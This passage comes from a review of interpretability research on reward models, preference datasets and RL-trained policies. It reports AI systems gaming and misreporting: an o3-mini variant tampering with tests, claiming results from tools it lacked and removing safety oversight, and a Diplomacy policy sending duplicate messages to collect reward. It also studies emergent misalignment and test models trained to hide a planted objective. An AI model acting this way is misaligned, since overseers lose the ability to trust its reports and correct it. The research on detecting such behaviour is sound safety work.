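The researchers did not give the flagged features readable labels. Instead, they added up the features' strengths at each token and highlighted the tokens with the highest totals. The highlighted tokens were the added words when the change was a stock phrase or trigger, but they were scattered over the answer with no clear pattern when it was a paraphrase.

The study therefore reveals less about what its reward models reward than the GPT-J study did, although its models are far better. Riggs and Brinkmann could say that their model scored web addresses lower. This study shows that a model is sensitive to wording, but not whether it penalizes informal language, favors particular synonyms or responds to something else. Labels for the 200 paraphrase features might suggest an answer, which a developer could test by rewriting answers to change only that trait. For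 example, if the labels mostly described informal language, making the chosen answers more casual should flip more preferences than swapping in equally formal synonyms.

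## Features that describe the preference data itself

The studies described so far looked for features inside a reward model. Researchers can also train an SAE on the preference pairs that reward models learn from, without using a reward model. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) did this for seven widely used datasets. Its method, WIMHF, first released in October 2025, finds ways in which paired answers differ and then estimates which differences the annotators favoured. The paper compared WIMHF with methods that use no SAE, which few of the reward model studies did. WIMHF describes only the data, and a reward model trained on that data may have learned something different.

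### An SAE trained on differences

An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Movva and colleagues embed the two answers in a pair, $r_A$ and $r_B$, with an OpenAI model that outputs 1,536 numbers, and subtract one list from the other:

$$e_\Delta = e_{r_A} - e_{r_B}.$$

The SAE learns to reconstruct $e_\Delta$ from a few features. Its training uses neither the prompt nor the annotator's choice, so a feature can describe any consistent difference between the answers, even one that doesn't help predict that choice.

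Feature strengths in this SAE can be negative. If feature $j$ stands for emojis, a positive $z_j$ means answer A uses more of them, a negative $z_j$ means B does, and zero means the answers don't differ in this way. An ordinary SAE sets negative values to zero, so it can't distinguish "B has more emojis" from "neither has any". In practice it learns two redundant features, one for emojis in A and one for emojis in B.

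Each dataset gets its own SAE with a dictionary of only 32 features, about four of which are active on each pair. Larger dictionaries contained more near-duplicates and did not predict the annotators' choices any better, but they captured more traits. On one dataset, a dictionary of 128 features gave 72 distinct features with reliable labels, compared with 24 from the default size.

GPT-5 proposes five labels for each feature. For each label, it reads a different sample of five pairs in which the feature is strongly positive and describes how answer A differs from answer B. Many labels are therefore negations, such as "doesn't emphasize tech solutions". A smaller model, GPT-5 mini, then reads 300 other pairs and marks which answer fits each label better, with +1 for A, −1 for B and 0 for neither. A label's fidelity is the correlation between these marks and $z_j$, and the label with the highest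 fidelity is kept.

### Measurable and expressed preferences

A preference pair comes about in three steps. Someone writes a prompt $x$, two answers are sampled, and an annotator makes a choice $y$:

$$P(x, r_A, r_B, y) = P(x)\; P(r_A, r_B \mid x)\; P(y \mid x, r_A, r_B).$$

The first two factors determine what the dataset can measure. If both answers always express secular values, or both always express traditional ones, the annotators' choices can't show which values they prefer. Movva and colleagues use the term "measurable preferences" for the traits that vary within pairs. Expressed preferences are the traits that predict the annotators' choices, which come from the third factor.

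Developers can find a dataset's measurable preferences from the answers alone, before paying for annotation. Annotators for PRISM and Community Alignment, two of the seven datasets, received the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 language models and differ mostly in tone and in whether they engage with subjects like abortion. Community Alignment's came from one model asked for four answers with "diverse values", and they differ more in content, such as whether they recommend luxury or a tight budget. A developer would therefore learn little from PRISM about what people value in travel advice, however many annotators took part.

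For expressed preferences, Movva and colleagues fit a logistic regression for each feature:

$$P(y = 1) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma\, \ell_\Delta),$$

where $y = 1$ means that A won and $\ell_\Delta$ is the difference in word count. Including length prevents a feature from getting credit just because annotators like longer answers. They report each effect as a change in win rate, which is how many percentage points more often A is predicted to win when A has the trait than when B has it. Since the order of the answers is random, a change of −31 points means that the answer with the trait wins about 34% of the time and the other about 66%.

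The paper acknowledges that these are correlations. Annotators may have reacted to something that tends to accompany the trait, but a reward model can learn the trait either way.

### What the annotators favoured

The seven datasets are PRISM, Community Alignment, Anthropic's helpful-harmless data, PKU-SafeRLHF, the Tulu 3 mixture, votes from LMArena (a site where users compare two models' answers) and pairs of Reddit comments ranked by upvotes. The researchers removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as those in mathematics and coding. They published 160 features with reliable labels, of which 98 predicted preferences. The share ranged from 7 of 22 features on LMArena to 29 of 31 on Community Alignment.

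The datasets conflict over unsafe requests:

| Dataset | Feature label | Change in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | "refuses user's request" | −31 |
| Helpful-harmless | "engages violent/illegal requests instead of refusing" | −14 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | "fulfills a harmful request instead of refusing" | −34 |
| Tulu 3 mixture | "fulfills requests that violate content guidelines instead of refusing" | +10 |

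Refusal had the largest effect of any LMArena feature. In the pairs where this feature was strongest, one model had usually refused a toxic request and the other had complied, and users almost always chose the one that complied. Users also disfavoured answers that avoided sexual content, by 14 points, and removing every pair that contained an explicit refusal didn't change this effect.

Developers often train on several datasets at once. If they combined equal numbers of refusal-versus-compliance pairs from LMArena and the helpful-harmless dataset, refusals would win about 46% of the time. A reward model trained on this mix might learn to score refusals and compliance about equally, or it might learn both datasets' preferences and apply whichever fits the style of the prompt.

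GPT-5 mini judged 10,000 pairs from each dataset for the same list of other traits, so their effects can be compared across datasets. Flippant jokes raised an answer's win rate on Reddit and LMArena but lowered it in the helpful-harmless data. A critical stance that emphasises harms raised the win rate on Reddit but lowered it on Community Alignment. GPT-5 mini applied the trait descriptions directly to the answers, so these comparisons hold even if a description fits its original SAE feature badly.

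The oddest result is from Community Alignment, where answers that emphasised sustainability lost 34 points. The printed pairs suggest that annotators disliked these answers because the emphasis was irrelevant. In one, a user asks for stylish outfits for a formal event, and the rejected answer recommends renting or buying second-hand for environmental reasons. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, since 75% of the annotators placed themselves on the left or in the centre. A reward model trained on such pairs could learn to mark down any mention of sustainability, even in answers to questions about it.

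### How much the features predict

Movva and colleagues used the features to predict which response annotators chose, and compared the predictions with those of a reward model trained from Llama-3.2-3B on the same data. They measured accuracy by AUC, which here is the chance that the predicted probability of response A winning is higher for a pair where A won than for a pair where response B won. Guessing gives 0.5. The last column of the table shows the features' improvement over guessing as a share of the reward model's improvement.

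| Dataset | SAE features | Whole embedding | Reward model | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 0.700 | 0.712 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.674 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.711 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.770 | 0.833 | 65% |
| Helpful-harmless | 0.587 | 0.647 | 0.789 | 30% |

The average share is 67%, which is impressive given that each pair has about four active features. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, a forerunner of the method, similarly found that five to ten concepts accounted for much of the preference signal across six datasets. The share would probably be lower if the mathematics and coding questions were included, because embeddings are unlikely to capture whether an answer is correct.

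WIMHF performs poorly on the helpful-harmless data, despite its better average across datasets. Most of the loss occurs before the SAE is applied, since even the full embedding achieves only about half of the reward model's improvement over chance. One reason may be that WIMHF ignores the prompt. Letting prompt and answer embeddings interact raised the AUC from 0.647 to 0.674, a larger gain than on most datasets but still far below the reward model's 0.789.

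A high share doesn't mean that the reward model uses these features, since two predictors can be right equally often for different reasons.

### How reliable are the labels?

On average, fidelity was 0.33 and 19.6 of the 32 features per dataset had a statistically significant label. The published lists are slightly longer, at about 23 features per dataset. Labelling the 32 most variable entries of the embedding differences instead gave 12.7 significant labels, and labelling the principal components of the differences, the directions along which they vary most, gave 4.9. This is good evidence that the SAE makes the differences easier to describe.

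However, the test is not hard to pass. With 300 pairs and a correction for testing 32 features, a label needs a correlation of only about 0.18, which accounts for about 3% of the variation in a feature's strength. The test also uses only pairs where the feature is active, so a label that is too broad, like "the word stop" in the example from Gao and colleagues, could still pass even though it also fits pairs that don't activate the feature.

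The refusal feature has the opposite problem. It is active on 16% of LMArena pairs, but a language model found an explicit refusal in only 8.8%. If both figures describe the same data, at least 45% of the pairs that activate the feature contain no explicit refusal. The feature may also activate on evasive or partial answers, which its label doesn't cover.

Some labels are too vague to act on. In PRISM, the feature "neutral, impersonal tone; avoids first-person opinions" raises the win rate by 5 points, while "avoids personal opinions; uses a neutral, informational tone" lowers it by 8. The smaller effect may be due to chance, but a developer with only the labels couldn't tell how the two features differ. The paper recommends treating labels as a starting point and reading pairs across a feature's whole range.

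Some Community Alignment annotators explained their choices in writing, and these explanations provide a more independent check because WIMHF never uses them. A language model compared 5,000 explanations with the four features active on each response pair. It found at least one match in 60.4% of cases, versus 33.3% for four random inactive features, so the features often concern things that annotators noticed. This doesn't confirm that WIMHF gets the direction of a preference right, because an explanation counted as a match even when the annotator liked something that the feature's label described as absent.

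Three machine learning researchers from outside the project also rated 47 features that predicted preferences, and found all of them interpretable and 41 helpful. These ratings measured whether the wording was clear and worth exploring, so a false label could also have been rated highly.

Movva and colleagues also compared WIMHF with *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024), which has a language model read preference pairs, propose principles that explain them and combine similar ones. They took each method's top ten features on each of five datasets. Of WIMHF's 50 features, 43 predicted preferences, compared with 28 of the 50 from Inverse Constitutional AI. With both sets in the same regression, the counts were 34 and 21. WIMHF also found that LMArena users dislike refusals, which Inverse Constitutional AI missed. A finding like that could justify training an SAE. But the SAE isn't always the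 better choice. On PKU-SafeRLHF, with both sets in the regression, eight of Inverse Constitutional AI's features predicted preferences, compared with four of WIMHF's.

### Relabelling and personalisation

If training on LMArena's votes makes reward models score unsafe answers higher, reversing some of those votes should reduce the effect. Movva and colleagues swapped the labels on up to 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest and trained a Llama-3.2-3B reward model on the result. This raised accuracy on RewardBench 2's safety questions from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would get 25%), while changes in the other categories were within the margin of error. Shi and colleagues had changed labels using features from inside a reward model, but Movva and colleagues produced a large effect using only features of the answers.

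The model trained on the original votes did far worse than chance, so it had learned to prefer the unsafe answers. The model trained after the swaps still got more than half the questions wrong. The researchers already had the tools for a simpler method, swapping the pairs that a language model marked as refusals, but the paper reports no comparison with it.

Some of the swaps may also teach excessive caution. In one printed pair, the user asks for an interview with a plane crash survivor who seems to have eaten the other passengers, and one model refuses. Many people would consider the request acceptable dark fiction. The paper doesn't report whether the new reward model favours refusing harmless requests.

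The same swaps changed LMArena's ranking of language models. Of 30 models, 16 moved by at least 50 points on the site's Elo scale, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112, enough to overtake Gemini 1.5 Pro.

Annotators within one dataset can also disagree. Movva and colleagues measured this on Community Alignment by fitting a separate coefficient $\beta_j$ for each annotator. The feature that varied most across annotators was the use of paragraphs instead of lists. Its coefficient averaged −0.37 with a standard deviation of 0.42, so most annotators preferred lists but about 18% preferred paragraphs. Personalising only this coefficient, using up to 16 of each annotator's conversations, improved the AUC on their remaining conversations by at most 1.1%. The gain is small, but a developer can personalise formatting this way without also training the model to tell people what suits their politics.

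### From the data to a reward model

WIMHF shows what a reward model could learn from its data, but what it does learn depends partly on the language model it started from. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with the same preference data and settings. They used them to score single words as answers to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama-based model ranked words about achievement and independence higher than the Gemma-based model did, and words about relationships lower. With about 77,000 training pairs, the gap narrowed at first but stopped shrinking a third of the way through training.

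More data narrowed the gap. In another dataset, it took about 100,000 pairs to narrow it substantially, and even then reward models based on a third family, Qwen, differed from the other two. These tests used only one-word answers, so the results may not apply to ordinary conversations.

One possible explanation is that few preference pairs contrast love with freedom, so the annotators' choices don't change the reward model's initial leaning. If so, a list of measurable preferences would be useful for what it omits, because a reward model has to rely on its pretraining for those traits. Running WIMHF on the training data that Christian and colleagues used would be one way to check this.

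The size of an effect in the data is also a poor guide to its size in the model. In the reward model training data that Bharadwaj and colleagues analysed, annotators chose the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when the other answer had none. When pairs were rewritten to differ mainly in formatting, reward models preferred the list 89.5% of the time. People judged the rewritten pairs in much the same way, so the models' preference for lists was not necessarily stronger than people's. In real pairs, other differences between the answers probably dilute the effect of a list.

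Changing the data and retraining gives stronger evidence. Bharadwaj and colleagues had GPT-4o exaggerate one trait in rejected answers, then fine-tuned the reward models with these pairs added to the training data. Disagreement with human judges fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, while RewardBench scores hardly changed. Disagreement over sycophancy rose from 40.6% to 44.4%, because the models already favoured flattery less than people did and the new pairs widened that gap. Data can evidently reduce a preference for vagueness, but this doesn't establish that the original data caused the preference, since the added pairs might suppress it whatever its source.

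A more direct test would take a trait that WIMHF found and swap preference labels until answers with the trait win half the time. Researchers would then train two reward models from the same language model, one on the original data and one on the balanced data, and use both to score answers rewritten to add or remove the trait. If only the first model favoured the trait, the preference came from the labels. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) applies a related design to policies. It links features of prompts to features of the difference between chosen and rejected answers, changes the preference stage of training, and compares the result with a matched baseline. It uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

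The best link between data and a reward model may be the 2024 GPT-J reward model, which was trained on the helpful-harmless data. WIMHF finds a 14-point penalty in that data for answers that express uncertainty or deflect, which means they lose about 57% of the time. A forum commenter counted a similar loss rate, 58%, for answers containing "I don't know". Riggs and Brinkmann showed by ablation that the reward model penalised this phrase. The only step still missing is to retrain the reward model.

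However, WIMHF would have missed that model's penalty for web addresses, which Riggs and Brinkmann found by looking inside the reward model. Only about 1,100 of the 160,000 pairs (0.7%) have an address in just one answer, while the rarest trait on WIMHF's list for this dataset occurs in 4%. None of the 24 labels mentions web addresses, though a larger dictionary might have picked up the trait from the pairs.

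## What reinforcement learning changes in a policy's features

Researchers have looked for evidence of a policy's objective by comparing its features before and after training, and by comparing the features of high-reward and low-reward outputs.

Either comparison needs a single SAE, because two SAEs trained separately number their features arbitrarily. Feature 500 in one has nothing to do with feature 500 in the other. If the same SAE reads both versions of a policy on the same prompts, the change in feature $j$ is the difference between its average strengths:

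$$\Delta_j = \bar z_j^{\,\text{after}} - \bar z_j^{\,\text{before}}.$$

A large change in a feature is weak evidence about the policy's goals. Suppose training rewards correct sums, but the grader reads only answers written in a box, and a "boxed answer" feature becomes much stronger. The feature may reflect only the policy's new writing style. It may be a success marker, which accompanies high rewards because good solutions usually reach a final answer. Or the policy may now have the goal of getting boxes accepted, whatever is in them. The feature would become stronger in all three cases. To distinguish them, researchers need a situation where they lead to different behaviour, such as a task where getting a box accepted takes extra work and means giving up the right answer. A policy that draws boxes only out of habit has no reason to do that work.

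Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) point out in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* that the features that differ most between two models do not necessarily cause the difference in their behaviour.

### Good reasoning or a finished answer?

Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, compared high-reward and low-reward texts from a public collection of reasoning texts from reinforcement learning, where rewards ranged from −1 to 3. They took 1,000 texts with rewards of at least 2 as examples of good reasoning and 1,000 with rewards of at most 0.5 as examples of bad reasoning. They then trained an SAE with 16,384 features on Llama-3.1-8B's activations on these texts. They used the rewards only to select texts, not in the SAE's training loss.

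The silhouette score measured how well the features separated good texts from bad. It is near 0 when two groups overlap and near 1 when they form tight, distant clusters. With all the features, the score was 0.005. UMAP, a method for drawing high-dimensional data as a map, was then applied to only the features that individually separated the groups. The score on that map was 0.79.

The researchers acknowledge that much of that jump comes from choosing features because they separate the texts and then measuring the separation on the same texts. It would be fairer to choose the features using half of the texts and measure the separation on the other half.

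Nagilla and colleagues also checked whether the separation between good and bad texts had anything to do with reasoning. A classifier that used only word and phrase frequencies reached an AUC of 0.83, or 0.75 on held-out texts. Another reached 0.70 using each text's length, whether its reasoning section was closed, and whether it had a boxed answer. Of the good texts, 99% had a boxed answer, compared with 69% of the bad ones. The median length was 1,211 words for good texts and 453 for bad ones. They conclude that the features mostly reflect whether a solution is complete.

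Completeness clearly explains some of the separation, but perhaps less than the paper suggests. The 0.70 varied widely between splits of the data (± 0.20). The word classifier still reached 0.83 after digits and formatting cues were removed from the texts, so the rest of the wording must also differ between good and bad texts. The subject or difficulty of the problems might account for this. A tighter comparison would use complete answers to the same problem, some correct and some incorrect. The training method, GRPO, samples several answers to each problem, so such sets should be easy to collect.

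In another control, they ran the same analysis with an SAE that others had trained on ordinary text. No single feature passed the selection threshold, and the 50 features that differed most between the groups gave a silhouette of only 0.02 on the map. The high score therefore depends on training the SAE on these particular texts. The ordinary SAE's features may still contain the information. The word classifier was scored by AUC, and a classifier trained on the ordinary SAE's features might also have scored well on that measure.

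Nagilla and colleagues name another control they did not run, which is to train an SAE the same way on texts from the same collection without selecting them by reward. If that SAE separated the groups equally well, selecting by reward would have added nothing.

Two features still had readable labels. One fires on symbolic mathematics, such as "matrix" and "theta", so it reflects subject matter. The other fires on words such as "think", "remember" and "must", along with some common function words, and at best reflects a style of explanation. Completeness is a success marker. Neither feature is evidence of a goal, and the researchers didn't test whether either affects what a model writes. The activations also show how Llama represents the texts, which may differ from what happened inside the policy that wrote them.

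### Training that mostly taught the answer format

Comparing the same policy before and after training avoids that last problem. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics. The model earned a reward only if its answer was correct and appeared inside a particular tag or box. They saved 13 versions of the model over 600 steps and trained one SAE on the combined activations from all of them.

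The change in each feature was measured at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. Every version of the model reads the same prompt, so differences in the wording of the answers can't explain the change. The feature labels are less reliable, because they come from the words the model goes on to write, while the SAE was trained on activations at the ends of prompts. The SAE also misses about half the variance in the activations, so it would not show any changes in that half.

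About ten features changed substantially. The ones that strengthened activate on arithmetic operators, the edges of formulas and the starts of new steps, while the ones that weakened activate on the people, objects and units in the problem, or on connecting phrases.

Du and colleagues tested whether the strengthened features matter by adding the features' directions to the original model's activations. The percentages in the table are consistent with a test set of 120 problems.

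| Model | Correct and in the required format | Correct in any format | Used the required format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.0 | 27.5 | 9.2 |
| Original with steering | 19.2 | 33.3 | 60.0 |
| After reinforcement learning | 17.5 | 30.8 | 53.3 |

Training more than tripled the score used for the reward, but when format didn't matter, the model solved only about four more problems, which could be chance. Steering had a similar effect, while steering in random directions did not. According to the paper's abstract, steering recovers about 80% of the gain from training. In this table it recovers the full gain, though that result is for the best of four steering strengths.

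These features are good examples of success markers. The format was part of the reward, and comparing the model's answers before and after training would have been enough to notice the tags. The SAE adds evidence that a few directions are enough to produce the change.

Another result shows why such a change needn't involve a new objective. Before reinforcement learning, adding a few solved examples to the prompt raised the model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 39.6% to 74.8%. After reinforcement learning, the model scored 76.0% without examples. The examples and the training also shifted the features in similar patterns, with a correlation of 0.46. Examples in a prompt don't change a model's weights, so training isn't the only way to produce the changes they share. On harder problems, however, the examples helped much less than training did (45.2% compared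 with 61.4%).

Training for 2,000 more steps did improve the model's mathematics, raising accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8% when answers in any format were counted. Du and colleagues found a set of features that the trained model needs for arithmetic. Ablating them lowered its accuracy on GSM8K from 35.8% to 24.2%. Ablating formatting features changed accuracy by less than a point, and ablating random sets of the same size had almost no effect. Strengthening the arithmetic features in the original model recovered only 6 of the roughly 34 points gained through training. The arithmetic features are evidence of a skill that a policy could use in pursuit of many different goals.

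### The toxic persona feature

In emergent misalignment, a model trained on bad examples from a narrow domain, such as insecure code, starts giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used SAE features to investigate the cause. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code and on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, with 6,000 examples in each set.

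Their SAE has 2.1 million features and was trained on the base model's activations on pre-training text. They kept it fixed and averaged each feature's activation over 44 questions that might draw out malicious answers, before and after fine-tuning the model. They then tested the 1,000 features that rose most by steering the model with them, and selected the ten with the strongest effect on misalignment.

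The most important of the ten features fires on quotations from morally questionable characters and, in chats, on prompts that ask the model to play a character to get around its rules. Wang and colleagues labelled it "toxic persona". Raising it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers in the style of a comically evil character, and lowering it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several of the other nine features concern sarcasm. Wang and colleagues suggest that the base model learned to imitate many characters from its pre-training text, and that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the characters who would give them.

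The steering test goes further than the work on reward models in one respect, because it worked in both directions and across several separately trained models. The change in the toxic persona feature also perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones.

The "toxic persona" feature leaves out much of how the fine-tuned models behave. Raising it produced more recommendations of illegal acts but not more factual errors, which most of the fine-tuned models had learned from their training examples. None of the ten features produced the same mix of bad behaviours as any of the fine-tuned models. "Toxic persona" describes a character or manner that affects many answers, which is broader than a style, but the experiments don't show that the model pursues a goal. A model with a malicious goal should stay polite when politeness would help it do harm, while a model that only imitates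 a villain would probably be openly hostile even then.

The follow-up by Dupre la Tour and Mossing makes a goal look less likely. They collected pairs of misaligned and acceptable answers from one model to the same prompts, and used attribution to estimate which features made the misaligned answer more probable. Steering showed that the resulting list contained more features that affect misalignment than a list based on changes between models.

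A second model, which endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't, had the same top feature. Steering with this feature increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable endorsement by 40%. The feature fires on long, heated political arguments and makes the model's writing more provocative. A tendency toward over-the-top writing could contribute to both attacking people and agreeing with them too readily, which are hard to explain by a single goal.

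A model trained on bad medical advice will have stronger medical features, whatever else changes. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) therefore compares such a model with one trained on good examples from the same field, so that changes due to the subject cancel out.

A persona's role in misalignment may also depend on how developers fine-tune the model. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) reports that ablating a persona direction throughout a low-rank fine-tune, which trains only a small set of added weights, reduced misalignment from 4.75% to 1.6%. Ablating a random direction left it at 4.4%. But steering the model away from the persona while training all the weights raised misalignment from about 24% to about 51%. Perhaps training compensated for the steering, and the compensation remained once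 the steering stopped. So even if a feature controls misalignment in a finished model, suppressing it during training may not be safe.

### What the persona study found for reinforcement learning

Wang and colleagues also tested whether rewards alone could cause the broad misalignment that GPT-4o learned from written examples. They trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, with a grader that rewarded either insecure code or incorrect answers about health, law and car maintenance, and o3-mini became broadly misaligned too. A reward gives a model much less information than a written answer does, so they suspect that broad misalignment is easy to induce, perhaps because the model already represents it.

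During reinforcement learning, versions of o3-mini without safety training became more misaligned than the standard version. This difference didn't appear when GPT-4o was trained on examples. This may be because reinforcement learning can only reward answers the policy already gives sometimes, so the policy's initial behavior matters more.

However, Wang and colleagues did not apply an SAE to o3-mini. Their evidence for a persona in that model comes from its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Models rewarded for bad answers mentioned characters other than ChatGPT more often, including a "bad boy" persona and "AntiGPT". This fits the explanation based on GPT-4o, but it doesn't show that a toxic persona feature grows stronger under reinforcement learning.

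The same gap affects their results on reward hacking, where a policy earns reward by exploiting a flaw in the grader. One version of o3-mini learned to cheat on about 80% of its programming tasks by tampering with the tests. It gave no malicious answers in the main evaluation, but it more often claimed results from tools it didn't have and more often removed safety oversight when that helped with its task. The researchers measured the toxic persona feature only in a GPT-4o model fine-tuned on written examples of cheating. The feature rose there too, although that model also gave no malicious answers in the main evaluation.

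The feature could therefore work as an early warning. In another experiment, it rose when just 5% of the training examples were bad, while malicious answers didn't appear until the share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. But a developer who saw the feature rise at 5% couldn't tell whether the model had a hidden problem or the change was too small to matter.

### Tracking a policy that learned to play Diplomacy

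Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, followed a policy, a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters, through 25 steps of reinforcement learning on Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate and fight for territory. They ran the policy's game transcripts through a different model, Gemma 3, and looked for Gemma's SAE features that became more or less common during training. These features describe the policy's writing, not its internal activations, just as WIMHF's features describe preference data.

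A language model labelled the features and grouped similar ones into hypotheses about what had changed. One hypothesis was that the policy increasingly wrote as Napoleon or another emperor. Others were that it divided the map into spheres of influence or switched to foreign languages. Yan and colleagues tested the hypotheses in several ways and got very different results.

Three developers of the training environment rated most of the grouped hypotheses as clear and helpful. Three language models then tried to identify which of two short passages came from later in training, with and without a hypothesis to guide them. Of the 29 grouped hypotheses, 26 significantly improved the models' accuracy, compared with 9 of the 20 hypotheses based on single features.

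That test is easier than it sounds, because the researchers took one passage from places where the feature was active and the other at random. A judge who is told that French becomes more common will pick a French passage as the later one, and will be right even if French was just as common early on. When the researchers drew both passages at random, the average gain for hypotheses based on features was 7 points instead of 8, so the way they chose passages may have mattered less than expected.

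People found the hypotheses harder to use. Across 32 volunteers, 7 of the 12 SAE hypotheses improved accuracy on the same kind of task and 5 reduced it. The hypothesis about spheres of influence helped most, raising accuracy by 52 points. The one about foreign languages lowered it by 28 points, partly because several of its pairs contained no foreign language. Only one of six hypotheses that a language model wrote from summaries of the games improved accuracy.

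These figures are rough. The study's 277 responses include those given without a hypothesis, so each hypothesis probably has only about eight responses. The printed gains are also all consistent with a single baseline of about 48%, which ignores differences in difficulty between pairs. The study still shows that expert approval is a poor guide to whether a description helps anyone.

In the last test, the researchers added ten of the hypotheses to an untrained policy's instructions, and its average score rose from 38.20 to 43.65. The reported p-value of 0.006 is consistent with 20 games in each condition, but the paper describes ten. With ten games, the same averages and spreads give a p-value between 0.05 and 0.07. The researchers also didn't test ten other pieces of sensible advice, which might have helped as much.

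Most of the features in this study describe style, and the Napoleon persona is the clearest example. One feature instead marked success in correctly ending a phase of the game. It distinguished two training runs from step 6 onward, although their rewards were similar until step 9. Counting the relevant commands would probably have revealed the difference just as early, and with only two runs, the three-step lead could be luck.

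The reward included 0.02 points for each message sent during movement phases, and the policy learned to send duplicates. It also began to write duplicate diary entries, which earned no points. Keyword counts confirmed both trends. Because the diary duplicates earned nothing, the policy may have learned a general habit of repeating itself rather than a strategy for earning points. One test would be to retrain the policy without the message reward. If the diary duplicates disappeared, that reward probably caused them.

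### Reconstructing a reward from behaviour

*IR$^3$* (2026) connects features to an objective more directly. It first reconstructs a reward function for the trained policy, then uses an SAE to split that reward into weighted contributions from features, much as SARM does. These contributions are meant to expose reward hacking.

The scorecard describes the reconstructed reward, and many rewards can fit the same behaviour. For the Diplomacy policy, one reconstruction might reward diary entries and another might reward repetition of any kind. Both would predict the duplicates in the transcripts, but they would predict different behaviour in a new game without a diary. Unless developers planted the objective themselves, they have no known answer to check the scorecard against, so they would need to test the policy in such a game.

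## Searching for an objective planted in a model

Developers who plant an objective in a test model know what it is, so they can check whether a description of it is correct. Nobody could do this for the GPT-J reward model or the Diplomacy policy. Developers can also hide the objective from investigators, so that knowing it can't bias their search. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic ran a blind exercise of this kind in March 2025 and that three of the four teams found the hidden objective.

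The check is only this strong if the investigators don't know the planted objective and have no easier way to find it. In two studies that examined SAE features closely, the researchers had already sorted the test answers by whether they showed the planted behaviour. In benchmarks where the investigators didn't know the objective, SAE features added little to how well they did without an SAE.

### Features that separate concealing from confessing

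An independent researcher studied an open test model built on Llama 3.3 70B. Its developers had trained it to exploit biases in reward models and to hide this. The researcher used 3,573 prompts, each with one answer that conceals the objective and one that admits it. They ran each answer through the model, averaged the layer 50 activations over the answer's tokens, and fed the average into a public SAE with 65,536 features.

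With so many features, about 3,300 would pass the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by chance. The researcher therefore applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests:

$$\frac{0.05}{65{,}536} \approx 7.6 \times 10^{-7}.$$

Forty-three features passed. Feature 4028, one of the five printed as examples, has a p-value of 4.5 × 10⁻⁶ and shouldn't be on the list. Feature 6725 often fires on stock phrases such as "As an AI language model", and feature 53054 often fires on praise for the question followed by a vague reply.

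The effect disappeared when the averages covered whole conversations. The researcher concluded that the pattern is confined to the answers, but the two conversations in a pair differ only in the final answer, so the pattern could hardly be anywhere else. If the answer makes up a tenth of the tokens, averaging over the whole conversation shrinks the difference to about a tenth of its size. The write-up also describes a paired test, but the published code compares the two sets of answers as if they were unrelated. Variation between conversations could then easily hide the remaining difference, which a paired test might have found.

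The researcher also ran the same answers through the original Llama, which has no hidden objective. The table shows how much more strongly each feature activated on answers that concealed the planted objective.

| Feature | Test model | Original Llama |
|---|---|---|
| 33404 | 0.0168 | about 0 |
| 6725 | 0.0122 | 0.0015 |
| 53054 | 0.0398 | 0.0200 |
| 57634 (did not pass the correction) | 0.0171 | 0.0283 |

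Half of the difference in feature 53054 already appears in the original model, so that half comes from the wording of the answers. Training added the other half and nearly all of the difference in features 6725 and 33404. But training a model to give evasive answers could strengthen its features for evasive phrases without them representing what the model is hiding. Feature 33404 is the best candidate for representing more than wording, though the researcher didn't describe what it fires on.

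Another control suggests that the concealment features don't represent the objective. A feature that did should respond when the model acts on the objective. The researcher repeated the analysis on about 57,000 examples that contrast exploiting the reward model's biases with not exploiting them, and the concealment features didn't distinguish the two (p > 0.5).

The 43 features therefore most likely reflect how concealing answers are worded. The researcher reports, without separate figures, that the signal also appeared in other releases of the data, but those releases may well share the same phrases. A better test would use honest answers that contain the phrases and concealing answers that don't. The study also didn't steer or ablate the features, so it's unknown whether any of them affects what the model admits.

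### Subtracting what other models have in common

In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, Wu and Che (2026) looked for features of the planted objective itself. Their method subtracts what a model shares with other models and searches the remainder.

They first trained one SAE on the activations of four language models at once. This "atlas" has 65,536 features. For each piece of text it produces a single list of feature strengths $z$, and a separate decoder for each model turns $z$ back into that model's activation. To examine a fifth model, they kept the atlas fixed, computed $z$ from the four reference models, and fitted a linear decoder $D$ to predict the fifth model's activation $h$ on the same text. The remainder is

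$$r = h - Dz,$$

and a second, smaller SAE learns the features of $r$. If none of the reference models has the planted objective, the atlas should have no feature for it, and the objective should show up in $r$.

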